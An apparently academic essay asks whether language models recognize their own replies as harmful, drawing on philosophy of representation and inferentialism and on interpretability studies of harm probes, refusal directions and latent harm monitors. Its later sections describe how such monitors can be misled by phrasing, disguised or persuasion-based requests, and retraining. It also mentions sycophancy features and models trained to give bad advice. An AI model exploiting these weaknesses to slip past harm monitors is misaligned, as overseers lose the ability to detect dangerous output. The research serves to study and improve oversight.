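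**Coherence.** A state that marks a reply as harmful shouldn't also mark it as safe, and rewording the reply without changing its meaning shouldn't change the result. Hofweber and colleagues applied a similar requirement to a model's answers, but here it applies to what researchers decode from its activations. Herrmann and Levinstein also want the decoding method to work for combinations of sentences. If it can decode the model's verdicts on "the first dose is safe" and "the day's total is dangerous", it should also decode the verdict on the two joined by "and". Without this consistency, we couldn't tell which of several conflicting verdicts the model believed.

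Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, ran a test of this kind on 16 models. They paired harmful statements, such as a claim that women are too emotional to lead, with safe statements on the same topic, and added "Yes" or "No" to each. A probe that had learned from the consistency of such answers, without labels, gave each version a score p between 0 and 1. They then calculated a contradiction index:

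C = p(safe, Yes) × p(harmful, Yes) + p(safe, No) × p(harmful, No)

Suppose the "Yes" scores are 0.92 for the safe statement and 0.14 for the harmful one, and each "No" score is 1 minus the matching "Yes" score. C is then about 0.20. If the "Yes" scores are instead 0.85 and 0.88, C rises to about 0.77, because the probe detects agreement with both statements. As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced the word "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". The results got much worse in the larger models, which suggests that the earlier results depended on the meaning of "not".

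The probe's score estimates whether the model treats a statement as true, and the harmful statements in the published examples are false. A model could therefore do well on these examples by detecting falsehood, without representing harm. True statements can also be harmful, such as one that gives a stalker someone's home address. To test for a representation of harm, researchers would need to vary truth and harm separately.

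**Uniformity** requires the same decoding method to work across subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic requirement, since it lets researchers find out what a model believes in areas where they don't already know the answer. To test a harm direction, researchers could fit it to violent texts and then apply it, unchanged, to the painkiller schedule and to investment advice that would cost a pensioner her savings.

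There is some evidence that truth fails this test. Marks and Tegmark, whose work Herrmann and Levinstein discuss, found that the direction separating true from false differed even between positively and negatively phrased statements about cities. If harm is similar, a model might have one state for violence, another for poisoning and none for fraud. We could still say that it recognizes overdoses, but the claim that it recognizes harm would be too broad. Better tools might change the result, because a method that located the state for each kind of harm could work across all of them.

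**Use.** The model should use the state to work out what to write. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a user going out in the rain asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. A researcher pushes the model's state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the state. In the painkiller example, a researcher could push the state for a safe dosing schedule towards "harmful". If the model then lengthened the intervals between doses, that would be better evidence than a general refusal, which may have nothing to do with the doses.

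However, a model can use such a state without behaving in any particular way. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs would help both a model that aims to tell the truth and one that aims to deceive, though the two would write different things. In Yetman's example, a driver who holds an accurate map the wrong way round reliably gets lost, and the map helps to explain why. A model trained to give bad advice might similarly represent harm accurately and aim for it. On the representational account, a model can therefore recognize harm even if it never refuses. But researchers need some idea of what the model is trying to do before they can predict how it would use the state.

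Othello-GPT is a small model that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Yetman describes how Nanda and colleagues found activations that tracked whether each square was "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they changed a square from "yours" to "mine" in the activations, the model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. The rules of Othello determine which moves are legal, but no comparable rules determine everything a model should write once it has marked a schedule as dangerous.

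The same research shows that a model can have a representation without always using it. Late in a game, Othello-GPT often computed its next move before it had computed the state of the board, probably because almost every empty square was a legal move by then. Similarly, a state that represents harm might guide the model's answer to a direct question but form too late to affect the next word of a schedule it is writing.

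### A state that can be wrong

For Dretske, a state carries the information that a reply is dangerous only if the reply is dangerous. Goldstein and Levinstein note that information in this sense can't be false. A theory of representation has to allow for mistakes, because beliefs can be false. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three criteria for saying that activations represent a property: they must carry information about it, the model must use that information in its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property.

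Harding wants representations to explain failures as well as successes. In one of her examples, the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it mistook "waltzes" for a verb. That explanation makes sense only if BERT can represent a noun as a verb. Similarly, a model might write the painkiller schedule because it misrepresents the schedule as safe. Or it might represent the danger correctly, in which case something else caused the failure and correcting its knowledge of doses won't help.

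To identify a mistake, researchers need to know what the state is for. Harding counts a representation as incorrect if it leads the rest of the model to treat the input as having a property the input lacks, which usually makes the model do worse at its task. Suppose that a direction responds strongly to a leaflet warning against overdoses. The response is a mistake if the task is to protect readers, but correct if the task is to predict which texts were rejected by human raters who rejected everything that mentioned an overdose. Calling the response a false alarm therefore assumes what the direction represents.

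Others doubt that this needs to be a separate condition. Herrmann and Levinstein consider it redundant for belief, because any state that can mark a claim as true can also mark a false one as true. Yetman rejects it because errors in a representation don't always explain failure. A map that shows Toronto's highways correctly and everything else wrongly would still serve a driver who keeps to the highways. The condition is still useful for harm, because researchers who adopt it have to say in advance which responses would count as errors.

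### From the concept of harm to the thought that this is harmful

A model might represent harm accurately and use that representation well without having the thought that this reply is harmful. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) distinguishes the concepts active in a system from its propositional attitudes, such as believing or wanting something to be the case. For example, finding that the concepts of killing and of human beings are both active doesn't reveal whether the system represents an instruction to kill people or to spare them. Even once we know the proposition, the system might believe it, aim to make it true, or merely suppose it for the sake of argument. In the painkiller case, all of the following could involve the concept of harm.

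| What the model might be representing | Example |
|---|---|
| A topic | This conversation is about overdoses |
| A denial | This schedule is not harmful |
| A supposition | If the user also took a cold remedy, this would be harmful |
| A goal | Make this schedule harmful |
| A belief about another text | The schedule quoted in the leaflet is harmful |
| The belief in question | The schedule in this reply is harmful |

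A direction found by subtracting averages gives one number for each token. Even if that number is high in every row, it doesn't show what the model takes to be harmful or whether the model believes it. Chalmers describes a method by Feng and colleagues that produces propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". One probe identifies the people in a text, another identifies the countries, and a third matches the people to the countries. An equivalent method for harm would have to link the concept to a particular passage, so that it could distinguish the leaflet's schedule from the model's own.

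Distinguishing belief from supposition requires a different test. Suppose a user asks for a story set in a world where a single 500-milligram tablet of acetaminophen is fatal. The model may need to represent the tablet as deadly while it writes the story. If the user then asks what to take for a real headache, that representation should no longer guide the answer. A belief that the tablet is deadly, unlike a supposition, should also affect the model's advice outside the story.

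Researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active when the model is being sycophantic. Chalmers suggests that this feature may reflect a trait or tendency of the model rather than a thought about sycophancy, since a person can flatter people without having the concept of flattery. Similarly, when Chua and colleagues compared harmful replies with benign ones, they may have found a state that models are in when they write harmful text, and such a state needn't represent the text as harmful.

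The representational account doesn't require a model to be conscious or to have a mind in the full sense. Chalmers allows for "generalized" attitudes, which even a thermostat has, since it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims for 70. A defender of the account need only claim that the model has a state that functions like a belief that its reply is harmful. But the state must be about the reply, and it must function as a belief rather than a supposition or a goal.

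### Objections to reading harm from a direction

The most familiar objection is that probes can find information that the model ignores. Requiring that the model use the information answers this objection in principle, and Harding proposes a way to test for use. The researcher changes the activations so that every plausible probe for the property becomes less certain, while the results of probes for other properties stay roughly the same. If the model then does worse at its task, it was using the information. Keeping the other probes' results stable is important when the property is harm, because the same activations may also carry information about whether the model is about to refuse.

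A negative result is harder to interpret, because a model may have several states that each produce a warning, and removing one would then change nothing. Yetman compares such a result to a house that burns down after a grease fire and a lightning strike, either of which would have been enough. Preventing one wouldn't have saved the house, though both contributed. Researchers can test for this possibility by running the model again with different states removed, separately and together.

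A second objection is that a representation can be coherent without tracking the right thing. Herrmann and Levinstein concede that a probe could satisfy coherence by tracking what most Westerners believe instead of what is true, but they reply that no condition is enough alone. A probe for harm might satisfy coherence by tracking what the developer forbids, since a consistent policy wouldn't both forbid and permit the same reply. But a representation of the developer's policy could do well on all four conditions, because it would be right in most settled cases, coherent, similar across subjects and heavily used. Distinguishing it from a representation of harm would take the kind of test that Friedman and Duede recommend, such as checking how the model represents a dangerous reply that the policy allows.

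The hardest objection to answer is that the direction might represent something like "sounds like what gets refused". Yetman partially defends probes that pick up a correlated feature. Cells in the first visual area of the brain respond to patterns of light on the retina, but the brain uses their signals as information about objects. A model might similarly detect harm through alarming language. This defence works only if the model uses the language as evidence of danger and discounts it when other evidence contradicts it. The state would have to be weak for the warning leaflet and strong for the calm schedule, and the model's writing would have to change accordingly.

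Experiments can sometimes show that a label for an internal state is close but wrong. Researchers first looked in Othello-GPT for black and white pieces, and only complicated probes succeeded. Simple probes worked once Nanda and colleagues looked for "mine" and "yours" instead. Grzankowski compares this to the long debate over whether a toad represents flies, shadows or nutritious things, which biologists and philosophers have narrowed with increasingly specific experiments. "Harmful", "alarming" and "likely to be refused" are similarly competing labels for a language model's internal state.

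A representation of harm may be harder to identify than a representation of the pieces on a board. Chalmers says that theories based on information work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, where how a system uses a state tells us more about the state's content. Harmful texts have no common appearance, as the painkiller schedule shows. Whether a state represents harm may therefore depend more on how the model uses it than on which texts activate it. This includes what the model infers from the state, such as that the user needs fewer tablets, and whether the model stops judging the schedule harmful when someone halves the dose.

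## The inferentialist account: recognition as a grasp of reasons

Suppose someone trains a parrot to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees a red thing, and it never makes a mistake. In *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, the philosopher Robert Brandom uses this example, which develops an idea of Wilfrid Sellars, to ask how the parrot differs from a person who reports that a ball is red. Both respond reliably to the color. So does a photocell, and even a lump of iron sorts its surroundings into two kinds by rusting in some and not in others. Brandom finds it uninformative to answer that only the person is aware of what they are saying.

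Sellars answers that the parrot can't reason with its remark. It doesn't take "That's red" to follow from "That's scarlet", to imply "That's colored" or to rule out "That's green". A person who has the concept does all this in practice, and on the inferentialist account, having the concept consists in this ability. A concept's inferential role consists of what entitles someone to apply it, what follows from applying it, and what applying it rules out. Recognizing a reply as harmful therefore means applying a concept whose inferential role one has at least partly mastered.

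The inferentialist account requires more than the representational account does. Imagine a model with an internal state that occurs only in dangerous replies and reliably makes the model add "This may harm you". The state carries the right information and affects the output appropriately. But if the model then recommends the same doses to the user's sister, its warning is like the parrot's squawk, a reliable response made without grasping what follows from it.

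### Grounds and consequences

Inferentialists are mainly interested in what Sellars called material inferences, which are good because of what their concepts mean and not because of their logical form. Anyone who understands "west" and "east" and knows that Pittsburgh is west of Princeton can infer that Princeton is east of Pittsburgh. Someone who sees lightning can infer that thunder will follow. Adding the premise "If there is lightning now, there will be thunder soon" would make the second inference formally valid, but Sellars denied that every good inference depends on an unstated premise of this kind. "This schedule adds up to 8,000 milligrams of acetaminophen a day, so it could damage your liver" is also a material inference, and a model that is excellent at logic puzzles might still fail to make it.

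Brandom adopts the philosopher Michael Dummett's idea that a concept has two sides: the circumstances in which it is right to apply it and the consequences of applying it. Someone can master one side without the other. Brandom imagines an infallible detector that lights up for all and only "gleeb" things. Its owner could tell which things were gleeb without knowing what followed from being gleeb. A perfect probe for harmful text would be such a detector. Knowing only the consequences isn't enough either. Someone who knows only that a soldier who is AWOL (absent without leave) is liable to arrest doesn't know what being AWOL is. Similarly, the model that Arditi and colleagues steered into refusing to discuss yoga had no grounds for thinking that yoga was dangerous.

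Consequences can also distinguish concepts that apply in the same circumstances. Brandom compares "I will write a book about Hegel" with "I foresee that I will write a book about Hegel". We could use "foresee" so that anyone entitled to say either sentence is entitled to say both. The sentences would still have different consequences, because someone who foresees writing the book might be hit by a bus before finishing it. Now suppose that a developer's policy forbids all and only harmful replies. An accurate detector of harmful replies would flag the same replies as an accurate detector of forbidden ones, but calling a reply "harmful" supports different inferences from calling it "forbidden". If the developer repealed the policy, the painkiller schedule would still damage people's livers, even though it would no longer be forbidden.

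### A battery of inferences for "harmful"

Suppose a model has just given a healthy adult a schedule of 1,000 milligrams of acetaminophen every three hours. If the model recognizes this reply as harmful, it should be able to make most of the following inferences.

| Part of the inferential role | Inference to test |
|---|---|
| Grounds | The doses total 8,000 milligrams a day, twice the maximum, and that much can cause severe liver damage |
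| What is not a ground | The friendly tone and the user's thanks don't make the schedule any safer |
| What follows for the user | They should stop, and should get medical help if they have taken the doses, even if they feel well |
| What follows for the reply | Whoever gave it should warn the user and retract it |
| What it excludes | The schedule can't be safe for a healthy adult friend |
| What would cancel it | Halving each dose brings the total down to 4,000 milligrams |
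| What would not cancel it | Taking each dose as two 500-milligram tablets leaves the total unchanged |
| What would restore it | Adding a cold remedy that contains the drug to the halved doses exceeds the maximum again |
| What it implies for the speaker | "I should not have said it" |

The last inference depends on who wrote the schedule. If another model wrote it, the right conclusion is that that model should not have said it. The battery is therefore also relevant to the authorship reading of the claim.

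The account allows for a model that passes some items and fails others. Brandom says a metallurgist understands the concept of tellurium better than he does because she has been trained in more of the inferences that involve it. Likewise, a model that can infer that the schedule is bad for the user, but not that it would be bad for the friend, has a partial grasp of "harmful".

Facts about the dose supply the correct answers for every row except the last. For that row, a test can score only what the model says, and an apology is weak evidence because, as Leighton points out in *Do LLMs Speak?*, human raters reward models for replies such as "You're right, I apologize". It would be more informative to check whether the model keeps to its retraction, for instance by declining to copy the schedule into a calendar ten messages later.

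Researchers should score the items in pairs that differ in one premise, such as the original schedule and the halved one. A model that calls every schedule harmful will answer half of the items correctly but won't get both items in any pair right. A model that guesses gets both right a quarter of the time, so its chance of getting five pairs in a row right is (1/4)⁵, or less than one in a thousand.

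Memorized answers are a greater problem, since many leaflets and web pages give the limit for acetaminophen. Researchers can avoid this by inventing a drug. Suppose that "velorin" damages the kidneys when the body contains more than 65 milligrams, and that the body clears half of the drug each day. Someone who takes 40 milligrams every morning will have 40 milligrams in the body after the first dose, 60 after the second and 70 after the third. The schedule becomes dangerous on the third day, and no leaflet contains that answer. Halving the dose keeps the amount below 40 milligrams, so the same change removes the danger here too.

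A model that passes with acetaminophen but fails with velorin has probably memorized its answers. The reverse result would suggest that it has the concept of harm but doesn't know or doesn't use the facts about acetaminophen. Both tests are needed because a model may know the facts and not apply them, as Kousar and colleagues found.

A recognizer should also be able to discount a misleading first reaction. Brandom's *The Centrality of Sellars’ Two-Ply Account of Observation* retells Sellars's story of John, who works in a tie shop and can tell green ties from blue ones at sight. After the shop installs electric lights, he discovers that blue ties often strike him as green, and he learns to say that a tie "looks green". According to Sellars, John is showing that he is inclined to call the tie green but doesn't endorse that claim, rather than reporting an inner appearance. He can withhold his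 endorsement only because he has other ways to find out the color, such as taking the tie outside.

Judging the leaflet that quotes an overdose to warn people against it takes the same skill. A model with that skill judges that the leaflet looks dangerous but isn't, because it takes account of what the leaflet tells people to do. Since something can look dangerous without being dangerous, a model that says only that a schedule "may look concerning" has not called it harmful, and a test shouldn't credit it with doing so.

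In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad tried something similar on a very small scale. Muhammad asked Claude Sonnet whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends, treated its short answer as a set of commitments, and probed it twice. The model remained coherent but didn't cleanly acknowledge what it was withdrawing. One answer from one model is weak evidence, but it is a reason to score correct inference separately from whether the model admits that an earlier statement was wrong.

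### Commitment, entitlement and scorekeeping

Sellars and Brandom also require a claim to be a move in a game of giving and asking for reasons, and a test score may not capture this. When a pharmacist says that the schedule is harmful, she undertakes a commitment, which Brandom describes as a task. She has to draw the consequences of her claim, find reasons for it and reject whatever is incompatible with it. Other people can ask what entitles her to the claim, and she might show them the label. If the label turns out to be for a different medicine, she loses that entitlement and must find another or withdraw the claim.

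Scorekeeping means tracking what each speaker is committed to and entitled to. A colleague who hears the pharmacist's remark can hold her to it if she later recommends the same doses to someone else. On this view, understanding a claim includes being able to keep score in this way.

The best current models could probably make most of the inferences in the battery when asked. Philosophers disagree about whether this would make them participants in the practice of giving and asking for reasons.

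### Whether models undertake commitments

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that it would not. When a person talks to a language model, only the person enforces standards of correctness, and only people answer for the consequences. The model's output is a possible move that counts as advice or evidence only if someone treats it that way. A more capable model would be in the same position, because undertaking a commitment requires a place in a practice where others can challenge and sanction you. Fenoglio accepts that no behavioral evidence could show that a model has such a place, even evidence from experiments in which models report on their own internal states. The paper leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems this standing.

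Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, defends a similar conclusion by comparing how children and models learn. Children learn from adults who treat what they say as right or wrong and hold them to it, whereas models learn which words tend to follow others. On Sambrotta's view, training on human feedback doesn't change the kind of norm models learn. Sambrotta uses Wittgenstein's distinction between conforming to a rule and following it to argue that models only conform to the rules of inference. Sambrotta therefore regards a chatbot's assertions as simulations, even when the chatbot gives reasons and retracts a claim under challenge.

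Others think that feedback does supply norms. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, argue that Brandom's theory suits language models because it explains meaning through inference and doesn't start from intentions or from links between words and the world. They find the normative element in human feedback. Raters compare two replies to the same prompt, and a separate reward model learns to give the preferred reply a higher score, r. Its error on one comparison is

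L = −ln σ(r(preferred) − r(other))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any difference between the scores into a number between 0 and 1. If the reward model scores a safe schedule 2 and the dangerous one 0, the error is about 0.13. If it reverses the scores, the error is about 2.13, and training adjusts the reward model to reduce it. The language model then learns to write replies that score highly.

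Human judgments of better and worse do shape a model in this way, but a trainer can also shape a parrot with crackers without giving it the concept of red. The formula records only that a rater preferred one whole reply to another, not that the rater objected to the total dose or what else the rater would reject for the same reason. If a model has mastered those connections, it must have generalized from many comparisons or learned them from text in which people explain their reasons. Feedback of this kind therefore can't establish by itself that models grasp reasons, and Arai and Tsugawa leave open whether models genuinely use concepts.

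One could instead hold that mastering inferential roles is enough, however a system learned them. *Why machines do not understand* (2023) reports Søgaard's argument that whatever has semantics also has understanding, and that machines are capable of inferential semantics. It replies that a model only applies a gigantic equation to symbols, which are as inert on a hard drive as in a library book. That describes the arithmetic fairly, but it doesn't settle the matter, because a model, unlike a book, can change its verdict when someone halves the dose. Sambrotta also cites Simonelli's *Sapience without sentience* (2026), an inferentialist treatment of language models, when discussing proposals that conceptual understanding doesn't require sentience.

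Hattiangadi and Schoubye, in *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless*, object to any view of this kind because they hold that words have meaning only through a speaker's intentions, which conceptual roles can't replace. If they are right, a model that outputs "This is harmful" hasn't judged anything to be harmful. Leighton replies to such arguments that maps and scientific models have no intentions either, yet people draw inferences from them and correct them when they are wrong.

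Leighton takes a position between the two sides. In this view, models are norm-sensitive, because they track rules of inference and adjust when corrected, but they are not norm-responsible, because they don't treat what they say as binding on them. Their outputs are "commitment-apt", meaning that they can serve as claims in a conversation, but the commitments belong to developers, deployers and users. Belshaw's *LLMs are "in the game, even if they’re not strictly playing it"* summarizes a similar view from the philosopher Pete Wolfendale, who compares a model's outputs to rumors, which people can question and trace even though no single speaker meant them.

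Leighton argues that models don't own their commitments, noting that a model may apologize for calling Sydney the capital of Australia and then make the same mistake in a new conversation. This is weaker evidence if each conversation involves a different agent, as Chalmers suggests, because the second agent isn't bound by the first one's apology. Leighton adds that memory across conversations wouldn't be enough. A model would also have to identify its earlier reasoning as its own, let that reasoning constrain what it says later, and defend, revise or retract it when the two conflict. But we could test for all of these, and a model could do them more or less well. So this part of norm-responsibility looks like a matter of degree, although Leighton calls the distinction a difference in kind.

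Sanctions are harder to provide, and Fenoglio treats them as essential. Yet a pharmacist stranded alone on an island can still recognize a poisonous dose, even if nobody will ever hold her to account again. Fenoglio could answer that the pharmacist learned her concepts among people who corrected her. In that case a history of correction is what matters, and models have been corrected to some extent.

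Fenoglio's criterion also implies that two identical models could differ in whether they undertake commitments, if only one is deployed in a hospital with rules for holding it to account. That may be a sensible way to assign responsibility, but a developer can't use it to determine whether a model lacks the concept of harm or has it and writes the schedule anyway. For that purpose, it makes more sense to require mastery of the inferential role and leave open who bears the commitments.

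### Infants and animals

A dog that refuses the kind of meat that once made it ill seems to recognize the meat as bad, although it can't give a reason. A baby seems to recognize its mother long before it can draw conclusions about her. If inferentialists have to deny that these are cases of recognition, their account may be too strict.

Brandom (2018) distinguishes sapience, which depends on having a role in reasoning, from the sentience that people share with many animals. He can therefore accept that the dog tells good meat from bad but deny that it applies a concept. Young children are a harder case for him, because he holds that grasping a concept means connecting it with others, so nobody can have just one. A toddler who says "hot" and keeps a doll away from the stove has made one such connection, and it is unclear whether that is enough. According to Sambrotta, some philosophers put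 chatbots on a level with early language learners, in an intermediate category called "proto-assertion". Sambrotta rejects the comparison because young children have an incomplete grasp of the norms of inference, whereas models respond to statistical norms.

These cases count for less when what must be recognized is harmful advice. A dog can detect bad meat by its smell, but the painkiller schedule harms people only if they believe it and follow it. It is hard to see how anything could respond to that danger, rather than to alarming words, without connecting the text to doses, the liver and what people do with advice. An account that demands too much for recognizing bad meat may therefore be about right for recognizing a harmful reply. Researchers can still use "recognize" in the sense that applies to the dog, but Chua and colleagues suggest more than that when they write that a model "knows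 what it is producing".

### Having the concept without applying it

Suppose a model makes every inference in the battery when asked, but has just written the dangerous schedule. It has the concept of harm, but it may not have applied that concept while writing. A pharmacist who could pass the same battery might copy out a fatal schedule while distracted.

Applying a concept doesn't require working through its inferences at the time. Brandom stresses that people can report that a ball is red without inferring it from anything. The report still counts as a judgment because they could use it as a premise, defend it or withdraw it. An experienced pharmacist may similarly see at a glance that a schedule is dangerous. A model therefore doesn't need to derive the liver damage step by step as it writes. But something in the model at that point must be able to serve as a premise, because on Brandom's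 account a response from which nothing could follow doesn't apply a concept.

Asking the model about harm would prompt the inference that researchers hope to find. They could instead set a task in which later parts depend on whether the model judges the earlier parts harmful. For example, a user might ask for a dosing schedule, a shopping list for four days, and a note telling a sister with the same back pain what to take. If the model writes a dangerous schedule, lists 64 tablets of 500 milligrams and recommends the same doses to the sister, its writing shows none of the consequences of judging the schedule harmful. If it writes the same schedule for the user but halves the sister's doses, it may have registered the danger but failed to act on it for the user.

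Researchers could combine this task with changes to the model's activations. An internal state would be a good candidate for the judgment that the schedule is harmful if altering that state changed the note, the shopping list and the model's readiness to retract the schedule, but did not affect how the model adds up the doses. A state that affected only a stock warning would be a poor candidate. Suppose a model passes the battery when asked, but neither its writing nor its activations show these connections while it produces the schedule. The evidence then supports saying that the model has the concept of harm, but not that it recognized its own reply as harmful.

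## What internal probes for harm detect

A probe that separates harmful texts from harmless ones almost perfectly may be detecting the model's judgment that a text is dangerous, wording that sounds harmful, or the model's plan to refuse. In most test sets, the harmful texts also sound harmful, and models refuse most of the harmful requests. A high score on such a test set therefore doesn't show which of the three the probe detects, and only a judgment of danger would support the claim that the model recognizes harm.

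### How subtraction can find the wrong property

Chua and colleagues find their directions with the same subtraction of averages that Arditi and colleagues used, known as a difference of means, but they also scale the result to a length of 1:

v = (μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the averages for harmful and harmless texts, and the double bars stand for length. A new text with activations h gets the score h · v, which measures how far h lies along the direction.

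Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show what can go wrong. Suppose the first number rises with how alarming a text's words are, and the second with how badly the text would hurt someone who followed it. Two harmful texts have activations (5, 3) and (5, 5), and two harmless ones have (0, 1) and (2, 1). The averages are (5, 4) for the harmful texts and (1, 1) for the harmless ones. Dividing their difference, (4, 3), by its length, 5, gives v = (0.8, 0.6). The harmful texts score 5.8 and 7.0, and the harmless ones score 0.6 and 2.2. A threshold of 3.9, halfway between the average scores, separates the two groups.

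The calm painkiller schedule has no alarming words but is very dangerous, so it might lie at (0, 5). It scores 3.0 and passes as harmless. The leaflet that warns against overdoses might lie at (5, 1), so it scores 4.6 and is flagged. The second number reflected the danger of both texts correctly, but the subtraction mixed it with the first because alarm and danger occurred together in the training texts.

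If the researcher adds the schedule to the harmful set and the leaflet to the harmless set, the direction becomes roughly (0.29, 0.96), and all six texts fall on the correct side of the new midpoint. Researchers compare directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The cosine between the old and new directions is 0.8, so fairly similar directions can still give different results on the cases that matter most.

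The calculation would be the same if the first number measured how ready the model was to refuse. The score might then be too low for a dangerous request that the model was willing to answer and too high for a harmless one that it was about to refuse.

### Two places to read a request

Chat programs put fixed markers around a user's message to show where it ends and where the model's reply begins, so a few tokens come between the user's last word and the first word of the reply. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that models represent harmfulness and refusal at different points in this stretch.

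Zhao and colleagues compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with activations at the last marker before the reply. At both points, the model has processed the whole instruction. They located one cluster for harmful instructions that the model refused and another for harmless instructions that it accepted, then checked which cluster the model's mistakes were closer to. At the end of the instruction, harmful instructions that the model had accepted were closer to the harmful cluster, and harmless ones that it had refused were closer to the harmless cluster. Just before the reply, the pattern reversed, and the activations grouped by whether the model was about to accept or refuse.

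Zhao and colleagues report that the directions at the two positions also differ, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Of the token positions they examined, only the last token of the instruction grouped both kinds of mistake by harmfulness in every model. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also reports that the harmfulness direction varies across risk categories, while the refusal direction is more consistent. Harm, like truth, may therefore fail the uniformity condition that Herrmann and Levinstein propose.

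Zhao and colleagues use "belief" to mean how close an instruction's activations lie to one cluster or the other. By this measure, some disguised requests lowered the model's belief that it should refuse but left its belief that the request was harmful largely intact. Retraining models to accept harmful instructions also had little effect on their belief that the instructions were harmful.

The grouping just before the reply could also mean that the activations there still represent harmfulness and that the model accepts some harmful requests because it misjudges them. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* addresses this possibility with steering experiments, in which the two directions had different effects on the model's answer when it was asked whether a prompt could cause harm.

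One reason for comparing these positions was that models refused less when Zhao and colleagues removed the markers. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar repeated this step on 18 models in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (2026) and found that it mostly made the replies incoherent. For Llama-3-8B, the number of harmful requests counted as accepted rose from 39 to 226, but the share of these that the model had really complied with fell from 88% to 10%. Many of the "accepted" requests would therefore be poor examples of a model agreeing to do harm. Mishra and colleagues kept the markers in their own tests, and their results still support the difference between the two positions.

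Zhao and colleagues turned the harmfulness reading into a monitor called Latent Guard. At each layer, it compares the activations at the end of a request with the harmful and harmless averages:

G = average over layers of [cos(h, μ₊) − cos(h, μ₋)]

Latent Guard flags the request if G is zero or more. Zhao and colleagues report that, on harmful requests that used persuasion, Latent Guard on the model Qwen2 was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model that Meta trained to classify unsafe text. If the result holds up, a model's activations can reveal harm in requests that it goes on to answer, as one would expect if the model recognized the harm.

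### What the words alone give away

A text-only baseline helps check whether a probe relies on wording. Researchers train an ordinary classifier on the text of the same examples, without access to the model, and see whether the probe does better.

*False Sense of Security* compared probes for harmful requests with a simple classifier that counted words and short phrases. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new examples from the datasets they were trained on, but the simple classifier was over 95% accurate on most of the same datasets. Many of the probes failed badly on unfamiliar datasets. The accuracy of one probe for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 99.4% to 15.2% on AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful instructions.

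The paper then replaced the harmful content of requests with something innocent while keeping the phrasing, so that a request about making a bomb became one about making bread. A probe for Llama-3.1-8B classified only 20.6% of the altered AdvBench requests as harmless. After the researchers rephrased these requests, the probe classified 96.0% of them as harmless. The content was harmless both times, so the probe must have been responding largely to the phrasing.

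This is strong evidence about those probes but weaker evidence about the models. In the two-number example, the activations contained accurate information about danger, but the subtraction failed to isolate it. A probe trained on blatantly harmful requests and ordinary harmless ones can separate them by phrasing alone. Better training examples might produce a better probe for the same model, which Mishra and colleagues also tested.

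### Separating judgment from a plan to refuse

Mishra and colleagues studied 15 open models from four developers, with up to 32 billion parameters. They used 38 "readers", their name for methods that turn activations into a harm score. Some readers were versions of Latent Guard, others were probes, and a few were refusal directions built for comparison. The researchers applied the readers at the two positions Zhao and colleagues had identified.

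They treat any such score as a mixture:

s = aJ + bP + ε

J is the judgment signal, which combines features of the request that are relevant to harm, such as its topic, the act it asks for and the context. P is the plan signal, which rises with the model's probability of refusing. The weights a and b set how much J and P contribute, and ε is the remainder. Mishra and colleagues call a score faithful to the extent that J dominates it.

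If the score depends mostly on P, it is a poor independent check on the model. Disguising a harmful request so that the model is less likely to refuse it will also lower the score, and a harmless request that the model wrongly refuses will get a higher one. Researchers can't simply measure a and b, because the model's plan depends on many of the same features that bear on harm. The probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the score tracks J or P either, since models refuse most harmful requests and few harmless ones, so J and P usually agree.

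To separate them, Mishra and colleagues used requests that some models refuse and others answer. For example, model A might refuse prompts 1 and 2 and answer 3 and 4, while model B does the opposite. Each model's harm scores rank the four prompts, with a rank of 4 for the highest score.

| Prompt | Refused by | A's score | B's score if it is the same as A's | B's score if it follows B's refusals |
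|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | A | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | B | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | B | 1 | 1 | 2 |

There are four ways to pair a prompt that A refused with one that A answered. In three of them, A's score is higher for the refused prompt, so π(A) = 0.75. If B's score is the same as A's, it ranks a prompt that B refused above one that B answered in only one pair out of four, so π(B) = 0.25. The disagreement statistic is

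Π = π(A) + π(B) − 1

which is 0 in this case. It is always 0 when both models produce the same score, since one set of scores can't follow two opposite sets of refusals. With the scores in the last column, π(B) is also 0.75 and Π is 0.5. A positive value therefore indicates that the scores contain something about each model's own decision.

A perfect plan signal would in theory have a Π of 1, but the researchers' refusal labels contained errors, so Mishra and colleagues estimated a realistic value using each model's probability of beginning its reply with a typical refusal word. This probability had a Π of 0.45 on 1,048 varied prompts. On the same prompts, Latent Guard's Π was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply. On a second set of reworded requests, its values were 0.05 and 0.42.

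Another test gave similar results. It paired harmful prompts that the model refused with harmful prompts that it answered, matching them by how often other models refused them. At the end of the request, the refused prompt had the higher score in 59% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. Just before the reply, it had the higher score in 76% of pairs. These results support Zhao and colleagues' finding that activations at the end of the request depend much less on the model's decision than those just before the reply.

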